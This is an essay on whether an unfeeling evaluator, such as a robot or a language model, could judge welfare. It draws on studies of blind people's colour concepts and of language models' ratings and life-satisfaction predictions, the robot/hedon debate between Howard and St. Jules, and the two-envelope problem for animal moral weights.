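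In an earlier experiment, described in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (Shepard and Cooper, 1992), six blind participants separated warm colours from cool ones but showed little sign of knowing the colour circle. Colour-blind participants produced the full circle when they ranked the names of colours, but when they ranked the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green. They knew that red and green are very different, even though the two didn't look very different to them.

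A map of this kind records only the distances between colours. We can turn the circle or flip it over without changing any of those distances, so Marmor had to put her maps in a common position for readers to compare them. She expected that if the early-blind students gained their sight, they still wouldn't be able to point to the colours the names refer to, much as Marianna can't tell which slide matches the sky. Similarly, a complete record of how one person's pains compare with each other doesn't show how strong they are compared with anyone else's.

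The more recent *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind and sighted people have a similar understanding of why things have the colours they do, even though they don't always agree on what colour a particular thing is. Marina Bedny, the paper's senior author, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that a common intuition since Locke has been that a blind person could learn isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would miss any deeper understanding.

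*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the 20 blind participants said bananas are yellow, while nearly all of the 19 sighted participants did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They reasoned in the same way about objects none of them had ever seen, such as gems that people on an imaginary island use for power. When the researchers asked why natural things have their colours, about a third of each group said that they just do.

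An evaluator that had read enough would presumably get the banana right as well, but it might find it harder to judge how large a difference is. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people also think of red as heavier than yellow, but to a lesser extent than sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes another study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. If learning about pain works the same way, an evaluator might know that a broken leg hurts more than a stubbed toe but underestimate how much more, and be unable to rank two kinds of headache.

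Blind people may also reach their answers differently from sighted people. Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in people blind from birth, "red" produced activity in the same brain areas as "justice". He said that sighted people also represent abstract ideas such as virtue in this part of the brain, which gets its information from language. He added that the evidence was still far from definitive.

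### Language models as judges

Blind people can still hear, touch and suffer, whereas a language model learns mainly from text, often with images or sound as well. Researchers disagree about whether language models have any experiences. If they have none, their successes show what a reasoner can do without feelings. Otherwise we can't be sure the successes show this, although it would still be surprising if a model had ever felt anything like toothache.

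*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings were about emotion or how easily one can picture something, while others were about the senses or movement. The models' ratings were most similar to people's for the qualities least related to the senses and movement.

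An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced.

| What the ratings were about | GPT-3.5's correlation with people | GPT-4's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad something is | Above 0.90 | Above 0.90 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
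| How much they experience it with their feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 was also trained on images, and it improved most on the ratings most closely related to sight. That fits the idea that images helped, but the two models differed in other ways that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

Judging welfare depends more on knowing what is good or bad for people than on knowing what they do with their feet, so these results are fairly encouraging. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other about which words involve sensations inside the body. However, all of these figures are rank correlations, which depend only on order. Suppose people rate a mosquito bite 1, a sprained ankle 4 and a drilled tooth 9. A model that rated them 1, 2 and 3 would get a perfect score, even though it badly underestimated how much worse the drilled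 tooth is than the bite.

Newer models don't resemble people on every test either. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people listed properties of abstract concepts, but with 21 language models. The researchers found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. But they found internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life in Google's Gemma models, and they cite studies in which models came close to people's ratings of how words relate to emotion and the senses. A model may therefore contain information about how people experience something but leave it out unless asked for it directly. That would be a problem for an evaluator that had to decide for itself what to look for in someone's life.

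In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task much closer to the evaluator's. They used survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries, including their income, health, employment and country. Four models that are now outdated (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) had to predict each person's self-reported life satisfaction.

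The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. The researchers also used regression, which fits a formula to some people's answers and uses it to predict other people's. The formula's predictions were off by 1.37 points on average. The worst model's error was 0.43 points larger, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues note is about how much unemployment or marriage changes life satisfaction.

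The formula certainly has no feelings. It presumably did better because it could use thousands of answers from the same survey, while the models had to rely on what they had learned elsewhere. For this task at least, having the right data seems to matter more than having a human-like mind.

All of the predictions, including the formula's, were worst for people near the ends of the scale, especially the least satisfied. This is to be expected, because a cautious forecaster who knows little about someone will guess near the average, which is far off for anyone unusually miserable. The problem was worse for the language models, so a government that used them to divide a budget would tend to underestimate how badly off the people in most need were.

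The models also underestimated the differences between countries. After accounting for things like income and health, people's own answers ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru reported much more satisfaction than their circumstances would suggest, but the models did not predict this. People in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe reported much less than their circumstances would suggest, and the models predicted only a small part of this gap.

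Some of these errors may not be about welfare, since part of the gap between countries could come from differences in how people use the scale. A forecaster who judged people's feelings correctly but ignored those differences would still mispredict their answers.

The models' error about income is harder to excuse. Satisfaction rises much more steeply with income in poorer countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted almost the same rise in both. A national habit of adding a point to every answer couldn't explain this difference in steepness, though a habit of spreading answers more widely could explain some of it. The models also gave too little weight to how free people felt, and all of them except Claude gave too much to education.

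Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on how people talk about a good life, since public discussion often treats education as a sign of success. To test whether similar wording misleads the models, the researchers gave them fabricated research papers. These papers linked one invented habit, such as listening to unicorn voices, to satisfaction, and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, to dissatisfaction. The researchers then tested the models on five new descriptions with wording between the two.

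In three of the models, predicted satisfaction changed smoothly from one description to the next. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that models often treat similar words as having similar meanings. This seems like fairly weak evidence to me, because a person who knew nothing else about living with dinosaurs might make the same guesses. When the researchers gave the models real findings from neglected countries, the predictions improved substantially but still weren't as good as they should have been.

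In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

A model could match a person's preferences more often than another person does, without understanding anyone in particular. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first story in a pair. Two people chosen at random will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a program that always picks the more popular story will agree with a random person 70% of the time. Majority preferences are useful information, but they wouldn't help with Olga and Neil, who want different lives. The program would pick the choice of whichever one was in the majority.

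### Checking judgements against what people say

Language models may only be repeating what people with feelings have written. This is a fair method, because the unfeeling evaluator is also free to interview people and read what they write, but it may work badly where there is little to read. The models in the life-satisfaction study were least accurate for poorer countries with less internet access, even though people there can describe their lives. Hens can't describe theirs, so the evaluator would have to rely entirely on other evidence for them.

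A more basic problem is that all of these studies compare judgements with what other people say or choose. If each person's feelings were scaled by a hidden multiplier of the kind Jevons imagined, the pain-insensitive patients would still match the controls on the written events, and the language models would still miss people's life satisfaction by the same number of points. These tests can show whether a judge reproduces the order of people's reports, and some can show how well it reproduces the gaps and ratios between them, but none can show that the judge knows how much anyone feels.

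The same is true of judges who have felt what they are judging. The controls in the pain study passed the same tests on words and faces as the patients, but those tests couldn't show whether the controls knew how strong anyone's pain really was. The accident clips are the only task where the controls may have had an advantage, and we don't know why. People who feel pain have learned from years of falls which ones hurt and how much. The patients could have lacked just that information, rather than anything that only a feeling can provide.

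We could try to separate these explanations by telling the patients, after they rate each clip, how the injured person had rated the pain, and then showing them new clips. If they eventually predicted the injured people's ratings as well as the controls did, experience had mainly taught the controls which accidents hurt, and the evaluator could learn that by asking. If the patients never caught up, however much feedback they had, that would suggest that having felt pain helps in a way that descriptions can't replace.

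## Whether experience reveals an absolute amount of welfare

Even if the pain-insensitive patients caught up and could predict how any injured gymnast would rate a fall, the controls might still seem to know something the patients don't, namely how bad a pain rated 9 is. On this view, people who feel a pain learn an absolute amount of welfare, one that doesn't depend on comparison with other amounts. St. Jules relies on something close to this view when he measures other animals' welfare against human welfare, and one of his critics used the example of an unfeeling robot to argue against it.

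### The robot argument

The critic is Will Howard, a developer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where St. Jules posted his essay. He writes that he used to agree with St. Jules. His argument assumes, for simplicity, that only pleasure and pain matter, that we should maximise the total, and that one could state the total in objective units called hedons.

1. A robot that feels nothing interviews people and builds a theory of welfare. It could get the theory right, and work out that breaking an arm is ten times as bad as stubbing a toe.
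2. The robot still wouldn't know how bad either of them is in absolute terms. If God told it that a stubbed toe is −1 hedon, that would mean nothing to it. God could play a prank and say −1 millihedon, a thousandth as much. He could even let the robot feel one millihedon of pain and tell it that this is what a stubbed toe feels like. None of this should surprise the robot more than the truth would.
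3. Theories of welfare are in the robot's position. They predict how pains compare with each other, and they are consistent with any absolute amount.
4. So feeling a particular amount of pain shouldn't change how much welfare we think one theory assigns relative to another. If we had a reason to think that theory B gives humans five times as much welfare as theory A, we should still think so after stubbing a toe.

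Howard calls this a heuristic version of the argument and says he got stuck on the mathematics when he tried to make it precise.

Ana wouldn't understand the number of hedons either, even though she has felt the pain of a stubbed toe, because nobody has told her how much a hedon is. If God adds that one hedon is the badness of a wasp sting, Ana and the robot both learn that a stubbed toe is as bad as a sting. This half of the prank therefore doesn't distinguish between beings with and without feelings.

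In the other half, the robot briefly feels pain. It isn't surprised, because it had no expectations, but it may still learn something, since people with no idea what to expect often learn the most. We could instead judge what it learned by what it can do afterwards. If God now gives it a full hedon of pain, it will notice that this is far worse than the first pain, but that is a ratio between two of its own feelings. After the first pain alone, it could say only that the pain was "this bad". The main dispute is whether someone who can say that knows an absolute amount.

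### Could anyone learn that one pain is ten times another?

Step 1 lets the robot have a ratio of ten, which is more than a ranking. For lengths, a ratio of ten has a clear meaning because ten short rods laid end to end are as long as the long one. Nebel argues in *The Sum of Well-Being* that adding up welfare across people would require a similar natural operation for welfare. He tries joining stretches of a life over time, joining whole lives, and joining statements about what is good with the word "and". He finds that each involves highly controversial commitments about the good.

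Ratios within one person's life raise a similar difficulty. Suppose Ana would accept ten stubbed toes, but no more, to avoid a broken arm. The broken arm is ten times as bad as one stubbed toe only if ten stubbed toes are ten times as bad as one. If they all happened in one afternoon, the tenth would probably be worse than the first, while ten spread over ten years might hardly bother her. We could instead ask what chance of a broken arm she would swap for one certain stubbed toe. If she says 10%, the arm is again ten times as bad, but only on Bernoulli's hypothesis that her attitude to gambles depends only on how good or bad the outcomes are for her. Or we could ask her directly for a number, as Stevens asked his listeners about loudness. The three methods might give ten, fifteen and six, and it isn't clear how we would decide which to believe.

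Ana's own experience doesn't obviously settle this. St. Jules is uncertain about the relative intensities of pains he has had himself, and doubts that there is any precise fact about them. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists as open questions whether the "intensity" of a feeling refers to a single dimension, and how, if at all, we can turn people's ratings into a scale on which the sizes of differences mean something.

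Interviews may not establish a ratio of ten, but experience probably doesn't either. The robot argument also works with a vaguer ratio, such as "several times as bad". If there were facts about which pains are worse but not about how much worse, the robot and everyone else would know less about welfare than Howard supposes.

### What rival theories have in common

St. Jules agrees that the robot wouldn't know, but he denies that people are in its position, because they can understand all value relative to their own experiences. He quotes Muehlhauser, who sprained his ankle playing soccer, didn't notice for five seconds, and then felt a rush of pain. Muehlhauser hoped that, whatever this was, nothing like it happened to fish. He didn't need a theory of pain to know what he meant by "this". Theories come later, to explain the feeling, and learning that a human brain has 86 billion neurons rather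 than 100 billion wouldn't make the pain in his ankle matter less.

St. Jules compares this with water. Suppose people had measured all the liquid water in the world before they knew what ice was. When they learned that ice is water too, they would conclude that the world contains more water than they had thought, but they wouldn't change their figure for liquid water. Theories about what water is can agree about liquid water and still disagree about ice. Similarly, he thinks different hedonistic theories can agree about how bad Ana's stubbed toe is and still disagree about hens.

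Howard gives an example in which two theories don't seem to agree about humans. Both set the same minimum number of neurons for feeling anything. Above that minimum, welfare is proportional to the number of neurons in one theory and to the square of that number in the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that a hen has ten times the minimum and a human a thousand times.

| Being | Proportional theory | Squared theory, if both agree about the simplest being | Squared theory, if both agree about humans |
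|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest being that feels | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Hen | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Human | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Howard thinks it reasonable to say that humans have much more welfare on the squared theory, as in the middle column. St. Jules would take human welfare as the unit and so hold it fixed, as in the last column. Both versions of the squared theory give a hen a ten-thousandth of a human's welfare. But compared with the proportional theory, the hen has ten times as much welfare on Howard's version and a hundredth as much on St. Jules's. Someone who isn't sure which theory is true has to choose between these columns.

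Howard replies that experience lets us test only what a theory implies about relative amounts of suffering. If a stubbed toe feels ten times worse than a papercut, we can reject a theory on which they are equally bad. But suppose a theory attributes suffering to a certain pain receptor. It may imply that ten active receptors cause ten times as much suffering as one without specifying how much one causes. That requires a further number, a scale parameter, and Howard can't think of a theory that supplies it.

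St. Jules answers that the theories don't have to supply a common scale, because we can construct one from what we observe. He points out that physicists could compare the strength of gravity in Newton's theory with its strength in general relativity. Newton's theory contains a constant for the strength of gravity, and physicists found its value by experiment because the theory doesn't predict it.

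This seems right but incomplete. Suppose a sealed box of unknown size is full of either feathers or lead. Lead is much heavier than the same volume of feathers, so before weighing the box we expect more weight if it holds lead. Then we weigh it and get 3 kg. If we had no idea how big the box might be, the result doesn't help us work out what is inside. But the box now weighs 3 kg whichever it holds, and its size depends on the contents. In the same way, if Ana can tell by feeling how bad the pain in her toe is, both theories have to assign that amount to her pain. They then differ on something else, such as how much welfare the simplest being has. Step 4 of the robot argument runs together two claims, because feeling pain might settle how much welfare each theory should assign to it without helping us tell which theory is true.

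(Even the claim that it leaves us no wiser needs some care. Being equally open to every amount, however large or small, isn't a coherent set of probabilities, because infinitely many equal shares can't add up to one. If we know that the box fits in a wardrobe and it weighs two tonnes, it doesn't contain feathers.)

Howard can resist the comparison with the box. A reading of 3 kg compares the box with other objects, and our two theories about the box don't differ about those objects. A theory of welfare, however, covers all feelings at once. Ana can compare her toe with her papercut, but if the squared theory makes the toe a thousand times worse than the proportional theory does, it makes the papercut a thousand times worse too. She therefore has no outside object to weigh either against, and would have to tell the amount from the feeling alone. Howard grants at the start that people can measure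 an amount of welfare by experiencing it, but he could drop this assumption, which his opponents need.

Howard and St. Jules disagree less about cases than one might expect. Howard accepts that for many pairs of theories it is right to treat human welfare as equal under both, because we have no principled reason not to, but he denies that anyone has observed this equality. St. Jules limits his claim to theories that try to explain the same thing. He concedes that on a theory where welfare isn't a matter of feeling, we might learn little about the value of a stubbed toe by feeling one. He also concedes that our observations don't pick out a unique scale, so several common scales remain possible.

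### Multiplying everyone's welfare, or one being's

Howard supports his view with the fact that utilitarian recommendations stay the same if we scale everyone's welfare up or down by the same factor. Every total changes by that factor, so the highest total stays the highest. Multiplying only one person's welfare can change the recommendation, as it did in the earlier choice between X, Y and Z.

A decision that depends only on total welfare often requires the exchange rate between two beings' welfare, but never the absolute amount. Knowing the absolute amount for Ana wouldn't supply that exchange rate. She could know exactly how bad the pain in her toe is and have no idea how bad Ben's is, unless she assumes that he is like her. Jevons worried that a hidden difference in sensitivity could multiply one person's feelings relative to another's, and the robot's ignorance of hedons doesn't affect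 that worry.

Some theories do depend on the absolute amount of welfare. If keeping a promise is worth 5 units of welfare on such a theory, we should break the promise to spare Ana 6 units of pain. But if all pain is a tenth as bad as we thought, breaking the promise would spare her only 0.6 units, so we should keep it.

The overall amount can matter even when welfare is the only thing a theory values. Consider a theory that gives extra weight to the worse off by replacing each person's welfare *w* with *w*/(1 + *w*) before adding. (Assume that nobody is below zero.)

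| Option | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Value of the option | Value if everyone's welfare is a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | **1.00** | 0.18 |
| Unequal | 0.2 | 4 | 0.97 | **0.31** |

The ranking reverses because the formula treats small amounts almost as a simple sum does. It would be absurd for the ranking to reverse just because we switched to a unit ten times as large. Nebel's *Ethics without numbers* develops a framework that avoids this kind of confusion by replacing the numbers with the properties they stand for. This lets us distinguish a real change in welfare from a change in the unit. In the example, the 1 in the formula stands for one old unit, so with the larger unit we have to write 0.1 instead, and the formula gives the original values again. If everyone's welfare really fell to a tenth of its level, the 1 would stay and the ranking would reverse.

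An evaluator using this formula would need to know how people's welfare compares with the amount that the 1 stands for. Perhaps it could specify that amount as the welfare of some familiar condition, such as an ordinary day of Ana's, and then it would need only another ratio. If the amount can't be specified this way, it is hard to see how anyone else could apply the formula either.

### Are there absolute amounts at all?

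Philosophers of physics have a similar dispute about mass. In *The (Un)detectability of Absolute Newtonian Masses*, Martens describes absolutism as the view that mass ratios obtain in virtue of absolute masses. On this view, a brick is twice as massive as a book because of how much mass each has. Comparativism takes the ratios to be basic. *Holism and Metaphysical Grounds* (2010), a blog post inspired by a talk of Shamik Dasgupta's, gives the example of a laptop with a mass of 2 kg. A comparativist must explain that mass by facts such as the laptop being twice as massive as the standard kilogram in Paris.

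In 2013 Dasgupta argued for comparativism, partly because he thought nobody could detect absolute masses. If every mass had always been twice as great, the ratios between masses would be the same and so, he thought, would everything we could observe. The philosopher Caspar Jacobs explains that people often call absolute quantities undetectable because they vary under a theory's symmetries, the changes that make no difference according to the theory. Multiplying every mass by the same factor is arguably one of these symmetries.

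Martens develops Baker's reply that absolute masses are detectable, at least in a weak sense. In Newton's theory, the Earth pulls a falling stone with an acceleration proportional to the Earth's mass. If every mass were twice as great and the gravitational constant stayed the same, the stone would land sooner, and a ball thrown just fast enough to escape the Earth would come back. Halving the gravitational constant as well would cancel the difference. The dispute continues. Tricard (2025), in *The squared mass-ratios puzzle for Comparativism*, describes absolutism as under heavy attack and notes that Dasgupta's claim of undetectability holds at least before we consider how masses make things move.

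Suppose instead that everybody's feelings became twice as strong tonight. Ana would notice tomorrow, if her memory works, because a stubbed toe would hurt twice as much as the one she remembers. A comparativist can accept this, because Ana is noticing a ratio between two pains. Now suppose that all feelings had always been twice as strong. If the laws connecting feeling with behaviour stayed the same, people might snatch their hands from hot pans faster, much as the stone lands sooner. But if each unit of feeling also had half the effect on behaviour, nobody could tell. Ana would make the same comparisons, give the same ratings and insist just as sincerely that her toe hurt "this much".

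On a comparativist view of welfare, there is no absolute amount for the robot to miss or for Ana to discover. "−1 hedon" and "−1 millihedon" would describe the same world in different units, as long as all the ratios are the same. The robot may still be missing ratios between beings, and whatever Mary gains when she first sees red. On an absolutist view, the robot is missing an absolute amount, but we would need a separate reason to think that Ana knows it. The robot case therefore seems to give some support to comparativism, and none to the idea that people who feel pain know its absolute amount. It can't establish that comparativism is true, because there might be facts about absolute amounts that neither Ana nor the robot can find out.

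Absolutists can point out that a pain seems to have its strength by itself. *The metaphysics of quantities*, an essay on the general puzzle, observes that a mass of 2 kg also looks like a simple, intrinsic property. But if it is simple, we have to explain why nothing can have a mass of both 2 kg and 3 kg, and why one thing can be four times as massive as another. Comparativists, for their part, have to explain why ratios multiply. If a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe and a stubbed toe is five times as bad as a papercut, the broken arm must be fifty times as bad as the papercut. We would expect this if each injury had an amount of badness, but a comparativist may have to accept it as a basic fact about ratios.

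Comparativism also seems harder to believe about pain than about mass. Imagine a creature that feels one pain in its life, in a universe where nothing else is ever felt. There is no other feeling for its pain to stand in a ratio to, so a comparativist apparently has to say that there is no fact about whether the pain is mild or agonising. Many people would find that incredible, because the difference surely matters to the creature. Comparativists could perhaps appeal to how the pain would compare with feelings the creature might have had. They could also reply that our intuition that there is such a fact may come from having thousands of pains to compare. When we imagine the creature's pain as agony, we presumably imagine it as like the worst of ours.

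### How good a standard is one's own pain?

Even without absolute amounts, people might use a felt experience as a standard, as physicists used a metal cylinder in Paris for the kilogram. *Holism and Metaphysical Grounds* points out that an object's ratio to the Paris cylinder isn't enough to fix its mass. The cylinder might have been twice as massive in relation to nearly everything else, so that an object with twice its mass would have been 4 kg, not 2. An object's relations to many other masses fix its mass. Similarly, if a nerve injury made Ana's toe twice as sensitive, she would need the rest of her experience to notice that the standard had changed, rather than everything she was measuring with it.

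Physicists could also take the cylinder out of its vault and compare things with it, but Ana can't do the same with the pain of her stubbed toe, because it is over. Another commenter on St. Jules's post wrote that they didn't know, at that moment, what intense pain felt like and had to go by memory. Suppose people remember a pain from a year ago as 80% as bad as it was. If Ana stubbed her toe last year and breaks her arm today, and the arm is really ten times as bad, she will judge it to be 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 times as bad. If both injuries happened last year, the fading affects them equally and she will still say ten. So some ratios can stay accurate when memory fades, and the robot was able to learn such ratios by interviewing her. In both cases, though, her estimate of the absolute amount of pain in her toe would be a fifth too low.

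Ana's standard is also specific to her, and the pain studies suggest that the same heat hurts some people more than others. St. Jules says that our moral reasons come from our own experiences and "modest extensions" of them, such as assuming that other humans' experiences are similar. A felt unit seems to have the same limitation as a person's own foot did before there were standard units. People could measure a room with their feet and get the proportions right, but they couldn't tell a distant carpenter how much wood to cut.

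Finally, Ana may not have access to everything she feels. The same participant noted that people sometimes tell themselves they are fine while suffering considerably. On some theories, a brain contains several conscious subsystems, and a person can report on only some of them. If Ana's brain had ten equal subsystems and she could report on only one, her stubbed toe would involve ten times the suffering she knows about, but it would feel to her exactly as it does now.

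St. Jules broadly accepted these points. He uses only the welfare that people actually access as the unit, and counts any hidden subsystems as additional moral patients. This keeps the unit the same across theories, but it gives up the claim that Ana knows the total amount of suffering in her own head. That total could depend enormously on how one counts subsystems. On the most extreme theories, parts of a brain count separately even if they differ by a single neuron, and the number of subsystems might grow exponentially with brain size. Assigning a small probability to such a theory could give one whale more expected moral weight than all living humans, which St. Jules finds absurd.

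An unfeeling evaluator can use the same kind of standard. Most people who weighed things in kilograms never touched the cylinder in Paris that defined the unit. The evaluator could take as its unit whatever Ana felt when she stubbed her toe on Tuesday, just as Muehlhauser meant whatever he was feeling in his ankle. It couldn't compare a new pain with Tuesday's directly, so it would have to ask Ana, and by Friday she would be comparing the new pain with her memory of Tuesday's.

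## Setting moral weights without a reference experience

The evaluator can ask Ana how a new pain compares with the one in her toe on Tuesday, but it can't ask a chicken how its pain compares with Ana's. The evaluator will probably have to act while still very unsure how much chickens feel. The usual approach is to give each possibility a probability and take an average. But the average has to be in some unit, and with moral weights the choice of unit can reverse the answer.

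### Ten chickens or one human

Suppose the same money could spare either ten chickens or one human from a similar harm. The evaluator gives a 50% chance that a chicken counts for a hundredth as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts just as much.

| | If a chicken counts for 1/100 | If a chicken counts the same | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human, measured in humans | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten chickens, measured in humans | 0.1 | 10 | **5.05** |
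| One human, measured in chickens | 100 | 1 | **50.5** |
| Ten chickens, measured in chickens | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If we measure value in humans, the ten chickens are worth 5.05 humans, so we should help the chickens. But if the evaluator keeps the same beliefs and measures value in chickens, the one human is worth 50.5 chickens, and we should help the human instead.

Brian Tomasik described this problem on his website, Reducing Suffering, using elephants instead of chickens. The problem resembles an old puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. You pick one and reason that the other is equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much, which averages to 1.25 times what you have. By this reasoning, you should swap, and then swap back.

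Holden Karnofsky faced the problem when deciding how to divide a large charitable budget. In a 2018 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he compared a view on which chickens count for nothing with one on which each counts for more than 1% of a human. If we measure in human lives improved, a 10% chance that the second view is right gives a chicken more than 0.1% of a human's weight, which would probably direct a lot of money to chickens. If we measure in chicken lives improved, a human may be worth an astronomical number of chickens on the first view, and a 10% chance of that has much the same effect as certainty. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it.

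In the table, switching the unit from humans to chickens leaves the numbers for "counts the same" unchanged and makes the numbers for "counts for 1/100" a hundred times larger. Let *h* be a human's welfare if chickens count for 1/100, divided by a human's welfare if they count the same. The ten chickens have the higher average whenever *h* is below 10, which is true if we fix the human value (*h* = 1) but not if we fix the chicken value (*h* = 100).

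*Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) states a condition under which we can safely use a unit of unknown size. We divide the possibilities into cases so that, within each case, every option is worth a fixed number of units. If the unit's expected size is the same in every case, the option with the highest average number of units is the best one. The paper is about money, but the condition also applies to welfare. We can safely use a human's welfare as the unit if finding out how much chickens count wouldn't change how much welfare we expect a human to have.

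Whether *h* has a right value depends on what we are unsure about. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know all the relevant facts about what the money would do and still not know whether she has to give it away.

If our doubt about chickens is factual, Tomasik thinks we can average their possible moral weights. Suppose welfare is simply the number of neurons that fire each second in certain parts of the brain, and we have counted them in humans but not yet in chickens. The human figure will stay the same whatever we find, so *h* is 1. But suppose we have counted both and still can't decide whether a small brain matters less. Our doubt is then between two moral views, and we could multiply all the numbers in one by 1,000 without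 changing what it recommends. So there is no right value of *h*, just as Ana's and Ben's gambles gave us no exchange rate between them. Tomasik therefore warns against averaging moral weights across moral views, such as by simply settling on 0.38 when torn between counting a chicken as 2/3 of a human and as 1/10.

### Why fix the human value?

St. Jules and Shiller reply that the doubt about chickens is mostly factual, because people already know the human side of the comparison from their own experience. If you prick your finger, Shiller writes, you find out how bad a pricked finger feels, and that is how bad it feels however neurons turn out to be related to suffering. Human welfare is therefore the same on both hypotheses, and we should help the ten chickens. (Howard aimed his robot argument at this step.)

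Chickens also make a poor unit because they may not feel anything, a problem that doesn't depend on whether we have a reference experience. If they feel nothing, a human would be worth infinitely many chickens, and even a tiny chance of this would make the average value of a human, measured in chickens, infinite. St. Jules concedes that, in principle, humans might not matter either, but few people take that possibility seriously. This is a good argument against measuring in chickens, but it doesn't show that the human unit stays the same size.

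There is also more than one human value we could fix. If an unpleasant feeling is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as a particular frustrated preference, then whichever one's value we fix, the other is worth 1.25 times as much on average. The two envelopes problem therefore arises even within one person, which St. Jules accepts. He would fix each human reference point separately, work out the weights of humans and chickens relative to it, and then decide between reference points by a method that doesn't compare them.

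St. Jules also looks for conclusions that hold for every reference point. Suppose that, for any amount of moral weight, a chicken is at least half as likely to have at least a hundredth of that amount as a human is to have at least the full amount. The chicken's expected weight is then at least 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of the human's. St. Jules thinks these figures may well be too low for suffering. He thinks there is at least a 5% chance that a burn or a broken bone causes a typical chicken about as much suffering as a similar injury causes a human, which alone would bring the expected weight of the chicken's suffering to around 0.05.

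### Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges

In its Moral Weight Project, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated the welfare ranges of several farmed species relative to humans. The researchers collected features that might indicate how strongly an animal can feel, such as the size of its brain and the way it avoids harm. They combined these with different theories about what each feature shows, and ran simulations to get a spread of estimates. Under every theory, they set the human range at 1 and the value of not existing as a subject of welfare at 0. Their median estimate for chickens was 0.332.

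A commenter on St. Jules's essay showed how much the average depends on the choice of unit. The project had given equal weight to 12 models, one of which used the number of neurons. Suppose a human is worth 389 chickens under that model and, for simplicity, about 3 under each of the other eleven. If a human's value is fixed at 1, a chicken's average value is 0.305. Fixing a chicken's value at 1 instead gives a human an average value of 35.2, which makes a chicken worth only 0.028 of a human.

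The commenter proposed using a geometric mean to avoid the problem. This raises each estimate to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, which gives about 0.22 in either unit. In our first example it gives √(0.01 × 1) = 0.1, so ten chickens count the same as one human. St. Jules objects that this doesn't maximise expected value, and that the geometric mean falls to zero if there is any chance that chickens count for nothing. A median doesn't depend on the unit either, but it ignores how much is at stake in the less likely cases. Someone who is 51% sure that a chicken counts for 1/100 of a human would use 1/100, even if they thought there was a 49% chance that it counts the same as a human.

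In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Shiller argues that the project didn't need such a remedy, because holding the human value fixed avoids three difficulties that affect other averages.

He calls one of them the pinning problem. We sometimes name an unknown amount and then calculate as though the name stood for a fixed sum. Suppose the envelopes hold $10 and $20. "The amount in your envelope" means $10 if you would gain by swapping and $20 if you would lose. You stand to gain or lose $10, but the calculation treats the gain as twice the loss because it measures the gain as a fraction of $10 and the loss as a fraction of $20, as if those were the same amount.

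The ratio incorporation problem is how to use a ratio once we learn it. Suppose an oracle tells us that a tuberculosis charity is equally likely to do ten times or half as much good per dollar as a lead-removal charity. If we fix the tuberculosis charity's value at 1, the lead charity is worth 0.1 or 2, which averages to 1.05, so we should give to the lead charity. If we instead fix the lead charity's value at 1, the tuberculosis charity averages 5.25, so we should give to that one. To choose between these answers, we have to know which of our earlier estimates each ratio would lead us to revise.

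Shiller's third difficulty, metric locality, is that two scales may have nothing in common. For example, we can't say how many euros equal 80 degrees Fahrenheit. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius is possible because −40° is the same temperature on both scales and a change of 100 Celsius degrees equals a change of 180 Fahrenheit degrees. The project's 0 and 1 are supposed to give theories of animal welfare a similar basis for comparison.

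This defence depends on treating brain size and behaviour only as evidence of how strongly animals feel. Some people think there is no fact about what a chicken feels beyond facts like these, and that we are just deciding how to classify it. On their view, the different theories are moral views, and there is no special reason to keep the human value fixed. Shiller also wouldn't extend the method straightforwardly to non-biological systems.

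Shiller also assumes that people have direct access to the range of their own capacity for suffering, though he admits that this access is somewhat mysterious. This is a bigger assumption than that people know how a pricked finger feels, because most people have presumably felt neither the worst nor the best state they are capable of. They have to extrapolate from the states they have felt and from what others say, much as the evaluator would.

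### The evaluator's several scales

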